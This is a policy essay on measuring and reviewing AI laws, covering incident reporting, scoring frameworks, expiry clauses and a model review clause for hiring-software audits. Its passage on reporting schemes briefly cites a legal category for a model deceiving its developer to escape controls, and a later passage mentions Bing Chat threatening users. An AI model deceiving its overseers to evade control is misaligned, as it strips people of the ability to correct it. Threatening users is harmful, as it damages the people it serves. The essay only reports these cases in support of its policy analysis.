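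The same team had no usage figures for deepfakes, so it used GitHub stars, which programmers use to bookmark software they like. A star doesn't show that anyone made a deepfake, and a popular tool can have thousands of users who never visit GitHub. The team found that deepfake risk fell after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, while later measures, including the EU AI Act, had no effect or seemed to increase the risk. This is weak evidence against the Act, because the data ended in September 2025, when most of the Act's duties did not yet apply.

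### Official reporting schemes

Mandatory reports should be more complete than news coverage, but existing laws require few of them. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

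In August 2026 an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The public learned about the breach because the companies chose to disclose it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. If the first yearly summary contains no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether the year was safe, the definition of an incident was narrow, or companies failed to report.

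Arnold and Llerena argue that lawmakers should require reports of unexpected events and failed safeguards even when nobody is harmed. This would help evaluators too, since such events are more common than disasters. They also object that existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. A brief first notice makes sense during an emergency, but evaluators would need a fuller report later on how the company detected the problem and whether it had seen similar ones before.

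Among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU has a binding duty in force for AI providers to report serious incidents, and none has a binding duty to report near misses. Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, 19 state no consequence for failing to report. No jurisdiction has a body whose job is to combine reports from different providers, so nobody is responsible for noticing if five companies each have one minor failure with the same cause.

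Financial filings can't fill the gap, although US companies face legal liability for misleading investors. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. For half of the incidents, the company mentioned that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. The filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to news media or elections. Companies have to tell investors about risks that matter financially, and harms to society may not cost the company any money.

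### Scoring laws on paper

Because outcomes are hard to measure, some researchers score the laws themselves. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) sets out 25 criteria in five categories, covering safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights and economic effects. Evaluators collect all of a country's relevant laws, strategies and guidance up to a fixed date. They then score each criterion from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified) and cite the provision that justifies the score. If they can't find enough information, they mark the criterion "not scorable" instead of giving it a 1.

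To do well on the measurability criterion, a policy has to state an objective, a baseline, an indicator and a reporting period, and name a body to collect or publish the results. This is a good checklist for legislators, and few of the AI laws examined so far would satisfy it. Article 112 of the EU AI Act, for example, sets reporting dates and names a responsible body but doesn't require a baseline.

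Measurability has little weight in the overall score. Each category counts for 20% by default, and measurability is one of six criteria in its category, so it makes up a thirtieth of the total. Raising it from 1 to 5 would add only 0.13 points to a country's overall score. A country could therefore score highly even if its laws were almost impossible to evaluate, so this criterion is worth checking separately.

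The scores describe what policies say rather than what effects they have. Even the category called "Effectiveness and Feasibility" covers only a policy's design and readiness, as Prabhakar and colleagues make clear. In their worked example on legal force, the EU AI Act and South Korea's framework act would each receive a 5 because they are binding, while Singapore's voluntary guidance would receive a 2. Companies in Singapore might still follow the guidance more closely than European companies follow the Act. The team has not yet applied the framework to any country's full set of policies, and independent evaluators still need to test whether they would reach similar scores.

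*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), another national assessment, goes a little further on incident reporting. It checks whether authorities have published records of handling specific incidents since 2024, and whether they responded to incidents in their country that appear in public databases. A government can't meet those criteria just by passing a law, but the criteria still measure outputs. A country with few serious incidents would also have fewer chances to meet them.

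Scores of this kind could become more useful if researchers scored each country's policies now, waited several years and tested whether high-scoring countries had fewer incidents per million uses. That test would require usage counts and consistent definitions, which most countries still lack. It would also have to account for national wealth, because richer countries may have both better-drafted laws and safer hospitals.

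## How to design review and expiry for AI laws

A legislature that has arranged for good measurements still has to decide who evaluates the law, what counts as success, what triggers the evaluation, whether anyone has to respond to the report, and what happens to the law if nobody acts.

### Who evaluates the law

The agency that enforces a law knows it best but has a reason to defend it. In US states that review laws before they expire, legislative staff or state auditors usually do the review and recommend whether to let the law expire, keep it with changes or keep it unchanged, according to the Mercatus Center. The enforcing agency therefore doesn't review its own law, although legislative staff still answer to the politicians who will vote on it.

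*Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* (Frazier) suggests that AI centres at law schools could serve as independent evaluators. They would be independent of the government, but not always of industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites research finding that most academic computer scientists had at some point worked for a large technology company or received money from one. Excluding all of them would leave few qualified people, so a law could require evaluators to disclose past ties and bar only those with current ones.

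The evaluator also needs money and access to records. US agencies told GAO that time and resources were their biggest barriers, and a government that expects an embarrassing result has little reason to provide more of either. Setting aside the money in the original law makes it harder to withhold later. The law should also give the evaluator a right to see records held by regulators and companies. Without that right, an evaluator of a hiring law would have the same problem as the students in New York, who could not tell exempt employers from those breaking the law.

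Bassini and colleagues want the European Commission to publish draft evaluations for comment before its quality board checks them. This would catch mistakes, but companies can afford to send far more comments than job applicants can. The evaluator should therefore publish the comments and explain any changes it makes in response.

### What counts as success

Frazier warns that a clause without clear criteria can leave companies guessing whether a law will last. The Cicero Institute (2023), which promotes expiry dates for state regulations, wants each review to include a new cost-benefit analysis using data from when the rule was in effect. Reviewers would also ask whether the rule had achieved its goal, whether it could be simpler, and whether an alternative, such as a tax, could work instead. These questions are sensible, but legislators also need to decide how well a law must perform.

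"Fairer hiring" is too vague a goal to test. A better criterion for a hiring law would be that the gap in interview offers between matched applicants falls by a quarter more than in cities without the law. Bassini and colleagues also want evaluators to identify the links between rules, companies' conduct and benefits to users. If the gap doesn't fall, evaluators could then tell from employers' conduct whether they ignored the law or obeyed it to no effect.

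Criteria fixed in advance can become outdated. For example, employers might replace software that reads CVs with AI interviewers, and an evaluator who had to study only CV screening would miss most of the problem. The law could let the evaluator add questions but not drop the original ones. It should also specify what happens if the evaluator can't tell whether the law worked, since this is a likely result for many AI laws.

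### A date or a trigger

An ideal expiry date would fall when a law begins to do more harm than good. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, points out that legislators would struggle to identify that date when they pass the law. Review dates are similarly hard to set in advance, especially in a field that changes as fast as AI. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) instead favours linking reviews to risk and capability thresholds.

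| What starts the review | Advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar date | Everyone can plan for it | It can come before the duties apply, or after the technology has changed |
| A capability level | It follows what AI systems can do | Experts may dispute the test, or developers may avoid running it |
| A serious incident | It gives reviewers a concrete failure to study | The harm comes first, and someone has to report it |
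| A compute threshold | Developers know in advance when they will cross it | Better methods can make a smaller model just as dangerous |

The notes to a proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describe a weakness of compute thresholds. A new way of prompting could make an old AI system perform much better on critical tests without further training. Under the treaty, technical reviews of AI development could lead to new thresholds.

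Casper and colleagues accept that compute is a poor measure of risk, but defend it for rules that only require paperwork. If the threshold covers the wrong company, that company fills in a form it didn't need to. The same reasoning supports using compute to start a review, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary report, but compute would be a much worse trigger for ending a law.

A trigger might also never be reached, or the official responsible might avoid declaring that it had been. A law can guard against this by setting a latest date for the review and using the trigger only to bring it forward.

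### Whether the government must answer

A government can ignore a good report if the law doesn't require a response. Most of the EU reviews in the auditors' sample got no reaction from Parliament or the Council within six months. A law could give the government 90 days to accept or reject each recommendation and explain why. Officials might still give vague replies, but a published refusal gives critics something specific to challenge.

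A law could go further and require the legislature to vote. Kysar's work suggests that such a requirement would be unreliable, because legislatures enforce their own procedures and can sidestep them. A duty to answer is therefore more likely to work if it falls on ministers or agencies, whom legislators can question.

### What happens if nobody acts

Suppose a legislature doesn't know whether a new law will turn out to be good or harmful. An expiry date makes a harmful law easier to end but puts a good one at risk. Expiry beats permanence when:

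p·H·r > (1 − p)·B·s

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the law is harmful | 0.3 |
| H | Harm of keeping a harmful law | 10 |
| B | Loss if a good law ends | 20 |
| r | Fall in the chance that a harmful law survives | 0.5 |
| s | Rise in the chance that a good law disappears | 0.1 |

The left side is 0.3 × 10 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the right side is 0.7 × 20 × 0.1 = 1.4, so expiry is slightly better. If gridlock raises s to 0.3, the right side becomes 4.2 and permanence is much better.

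Rearranged, the condition is r/s > (1 − p)·B / (p·H). With these numbers, the right side is 14/3, so an expiry date has to raise the chance of ending a harmful law by about 4.7 times as much as it raises the chance of losing a good one.

If laws lapse for reasons unrelated to their quality, r and s are equal. Expiry is then worthwhile only if p·H is greater than (1 − p)·B, that is, if the legislature expects the law to do more harm than good. A legislature that believes this shouldn't pass the law at all. Expiry therefore makes sense only if legislators can tell good laws from bad ones at the deadline.

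Nobody has good estimates of r or s. The legal scholar Bar-Siman-Tov says there are few empirical studies of how legislatures use temporary laws. The American cases discussed earlier are discouraging, because well-organised supporters kept the internet tax ban in force (a low r), while deadlock ended powers that most legislators wanted to keep (a high s).

The model also leaves out the effort of passing the law again, which could easily outweigh a margin of 0.1. But Gersen reasons that temporary laws are almost certainly easier to pass the first time, and that opponents have little reason to fight for the repeal of a law that will soon end anyway. It is therefore unclear whether temporary or permanent laws take more effort overall.

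Whether an AI law should expire by default depends on the kind of law. An evaluator could plausibly find out within five years whether a law on AI in hiring had reduced discrimination, but probably not whether a law against rare disasters had worked. For a law against rare disasters, r and s would therefore be close together, and the loss from ending a good law could be enormous. Such a law should stay in force by default, with frequent reviews and a duty to respond to them.

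### The case for expiry

Supporters of expiry argue that technology quickly makes rules obsolete. Frazier cites US rules that require truck drivers to set out warning triangles after stopping at the roadside. A driverless truck has nobody to do this, and when Frazier wrote, regulators had not yet approved warning lights on the truck as an alternative. An expiry date would have put pressure on them to decide. But if they had missed the deadline, the duty would also have ended for ordinary trucks, where it still makes sense.

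Expiry also counteracts inertia. People who benefit from an existing programme tend to fight harder to keep it than others do to change it, and its authors may be unwilling to admit a mistake. Alexander Hamilton made a related argument for the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. Congress would have to debate the army and vote openly at least that often, giving opponents a regular chance to alert the public. Gersen notes that this assumes a bad policy is harder to pass repeatedly than once, which is plausible but not obviously true.

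The third argument is that legislators learn from experience. Frazier notes that US agencies changed about 90% of the rules they reviewed under President Obama, and infers that legislators probably get many statutes wrong too. This is weak evidence, because agencies seem to have mostly reviewed rules they already meant to change, but the general point about learning still holds.

Gersen's argument that alarm about a new risk can produce excessive laws is less convincing for AI. Kysar replies that people also underreact to risks. They tend to accept dangers they already live with, and they give immediate losses more weight than later ones. Legislators fought for decades to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes. If the first AI laws are too weak, letting them expire makes the problem worse.

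### Objections to expiry

Companies dislike not knowing which rules will apply in three years, but an expiry date at least tells them when the rules may change. Permanent laws aren't always predictable either. Colorado repealed its AI Act, which had no expiry date, before it applied. Ranchordas (2015) argues in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary to keep laws in step with society, which makes them more certain in the long run.

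A more serious problem is that companies may wait for a law to expire. Suppose an employer can avoid $2 million a year in penalties by spending $6 million on a better hiring system (invented figures). The system pays for itself in three years, but if the law has two years left and the employer doesn't expect a renewal, paying the penalties is cheaper. Kysar notes that this also distorts the evidence, because legislators see a weaker response than a permanent law might have produced. A longer first term would help, as long as companies remain liable after expiry for what they did before it.

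Each deadline also invites lobbying. Kysar argues that the threat of expiry lets legislators extract more campaign contributions and other favours from interest groups. Gersen is more hopeful, because repeated dealings could give lobbyists a reason to be honest. Kysar answers that frequent contact can lead legislators to serve the lobbyists. In 1977, the US Senate considered a bill to put all federal programmes on a five-year expiry schedule, and interest groups successfully lobbied to exempt tax breaks. An independent public report would give applicants and patients some help against better-organised companies. Longer terms before expiry would also reduce the occasions for lobbying.

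Gridlock is the hardest objection to answer, because a better evaluation doesn't help if legislators are fighting about something else. For this and other reasons, Kysar recommends a general presumption against expiry, but a weaker one for emergency and experimental laws. Gersen favours expiry for laws about new risks. The two positions are fairly close on AI laws designed as real experiments, but few AI laws are designed that way.

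### Middle courses

A legislature can put an expiry date on one part of a law rather than on the whole law, as Utah did with an AI law. In New York's law on AI in state agencies, only the provision that restricts the state from replacing workers with AI has an expiry date. It will end in July 2028, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Worker AI Protections to Sunset in 2028 Under Hochul Changes* (2024).

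If only one provision expires, a lapse does less damage. But New York's expiry date came from a last-minute deal to secure the governor's signature, which suggests that politics, more than uncertainty about the provision's effects, determined what would expire. The final law also doesn't require agencies to test AI for risks to civil liberties before using it, so legislators will have less evidence when they decide what to do in 2028.

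A fallback rule replaces an expired provision with a simpler one. Suppose the fallback keeps 80% of a good law's benefits and only 20% of a harmful law's damage. In the model, expiry would put 4 of the 20 units of benefit at risk and could still remove 8 of the 10 units of harm. Even with gridlock (s = 0.3), expiry would be the better option, by 1.2 to 0.84. These percentages are invented and generous to the fallback. People who prefer the fallback would also have a reason to block any renewal, so legislators should choose one they would accept permanently.

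Legislatures can also let an agency update technical thresholds. This avoids a full vote every time models change, but it may not be quick. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that a US agency would probably have to publish changes to its criteria for certifying AI models and invite comments. The White House would ordinarily review significant changes too. Some AI rules might qualify for exceptions covering military matters, foreign affairs or emergencies.

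Dickinson warns in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that procedures like these lead agencies to avoid making rules and rely on informal guidance, which is less transparent. A statute could reduce both problems by limiting how far the agency may move a threshold and requiring it to publish its reasons.

Phased enforcement can produce better evidence if legislators plan it for that purpose. The EU AI Act's stages cover different duties or products, such as hiring software first and medical devices later, so evaluators would learn little about either by comparing them.

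A more useful rollout would apply the same duty to similar employers at different times. Suppose a city has 1,000 covered employers and picks 500 by lottery to comply a year early. The gap in interview rates between matched men and women falls from 6 percentage points to 4 at those employers, and from 6 to 5 at the rest (invented figures). The estimated effect of the duty is therefore to narrow the gap by 1 percentage point.

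Some people may object that applicants to the other 500 go without protection for a year. The city could instead apply the duty to every employer and choose by lottery which ones to inspect first. This would measure the effect of inspections rather than of the whole law, but it is easier to defend because few agencies can inspect every employer at once. Under either design, the estimated effect would shrink if vendors improved their software for all customers. A lottery is little use for laws on the most powerful AI models, because very few companies make such models.

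Frazier also proposes "sunrise" clauses, under which a law takes effect only after the regulator has shown that it can enforce the law. California's privacy agency, for example, missed its deadlines for writing rules, and a court delayed enforcement of those rules. Waiting until the regulator has a minimum number of trained staff would avoid this. However, a government that opposed the law could block it by refusing to hire anyone, so a sunrise clause needs a date on which the law takes effect regardless.

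A regulatory sandbox tests exceptions to the rules. *Experimental lawmaking in the EU* (Ranchordas, 2021) defines it as a temporary scheme that waives or modifies requirements, or offers tailored guidance, for a limited number of participants. The EU AI Act provides for sandboxes, where companies and regulators can work out how to turn abstract legal requirements into practical tests. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) describes widespread uncertainty about how to do this.

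Sandboxes are less useful for showing whether a rule is needed. In *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, Ranchordas (2021) argues that poor design limits sandboxes' internal validity, meaning the confidence that the rule change caused the results. Regulators could improve this by choosing participants by lottery from qualified applicants and also tracking the applicants who weren't chosen.

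The *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act*, a bill that the conservative group ALEC wrote for US states, combines temporary relief from rules with a "learning laboratory" like Utah's. Its state office would inventory the AI that state agencies use, which could form part of a baseline. The office would also look for barriers to AI development and gaps in the law. An evaluator would need to look just as hard for harm that existing rules prevent.

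### Whether to act before there is evidence

All these designs assume that legislators should act now and correct mistakes later, but some scholars would rather they waited. Dickinson argues that general laws on fraud, injury and contracts can already deal with most problems caused by AI, and that special statutes tend to favour large companies. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that good policy comes from experience and that early regulation cuts the learning short. But legislators will learn little by waiting if nobody records what happens in the meantime.

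In a 2024 article, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that too high a standard makes the evidence harder to get.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information.

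They propose 15 measures of this kind, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine by February 2025, while the United States had adopted only one, a government AI institute.

Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, but Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court. A good record can also be misleading, as it was with the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

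They also criticise the 2024 article for proposing vague milestones and report that five of its authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. The article later acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but did not list them. Such ties are a reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

The two sides then moved closer to agreement. In July 2025, Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors recommended that governments require more disclosure from AI companies, encourage testing before release, monitor harm afterwards and protect independent researchers. They also suggested agreeing in advance which evidence should lead to which response. People can agree on such a plan even if they disagree about what the evidence will show, which is also the appeal of a trigger. The main open question is how much evidence governments should have before imposing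 a burdensome restriction.

Casper and colleagues are right about record-keeping, because nobody can go back and collect a missing baseline. Their argument about costs is less convincing. They note that leading developers have already promised to do some of this work, but those promises are weak evidence of how much it would burden a new competitor.

The distinction between process and substantive rules also helps decide what should expire. Duties that produce data should usually be permanent, because later evaluators need an unbroken record. The best candidates for expiry are costly restrictions that legislators adopted on weak evidence, if a few years of data could show whether they work.

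### A model clause

The clause below is for a law that requires employers to have their hiring software audited for bias. The numbers are illustrative.

> 1. This law aims to narrow the gap in interview offers between equally qualified applicants of different sexes and races. It succeeds if, after four years, the gap has narrowed by at least a quarter more than in comparison cities.

A stated target prevents the government from choosing a flattering one later. A quarter is somewhat arbitrary, but legislators can argue about it before anyone knows the result.

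> 2. The statistics office will measure the gap with matched applications every year, starting a year before the duties apply. Employers must keep their selection records from the day this law passes.

The first year provides the baseline. Matched applications don't depend on employers' honesty, while the employers' own records cover real applicants.

> 3. The state auditor will appoint an evaluator who does not enforce this law and has no current financial ties to the companies it affects. The evaluator may inspect the records of regulators, employers and software vendors, and must keep personal data confidential. This law sets aside the money for the work.

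This avoids the most obvious conflicts of interest. It also means the evaluator doesn't have to ask the regulator for money or employers for permission.

> 4. For the first two years, the regulator will choose by lottery which employers to inspect.

The lottery creates a comparison group within the city at little extra cost. Complaints about particular employers should still lead to inspections, which the evaluator would analyse separately.

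> 5. The evaluator will publish a report four years after the duties begin to apply. The auditor will order an earlier report if a yearly survey shows that more than a fifth of applicants are screened by tools outside this law's definition.

Four years gives employers time to comply and the evaluator time to collect at least three years of data. The trigger is there in case employers switch to tools the law doesn't cover.

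> 6. The government will publish a reasoned answer to each recommendation within 90 days.

The deadline leaves time for legislators to question the answer before they vote.

> 7. The duty to audit software ends 18 months after the four-year report is due, unless the legislature renews it for up to six years. The duties to notify applicants and keep records continue. If the report is late, the end date is postponed by the same amount of time, up to one year.

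The expensive duty expires unless its renewal can be justified, while the cheaper ones stay in force and continue to provide data. Employers have at least five and a half years to recover the cost of better software. The extension prevents the law from expiring because a report is late, and the limit on the extension prevents officials from using delays to keep the law in force indefinitely.

> 8. If the evaluator cannot tell whether the law has succeeded, the duty to audit continues for three more years while the evaluator collects the missing data. The duty can be extended in this way only once.

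Without this rule, a good law could expire merely because the evidence was unclear. The rule also gives employers who dislike the law a reason to supply good data, since poor data would keep the law in force longer. The limit prevents an unproven law from being renewed indefinitely.

> 9. Employers remain liable for violations committed while the duty applied.

An employer that ignores the law in its final year then can't escape the penalty by waiting for the law to expire.
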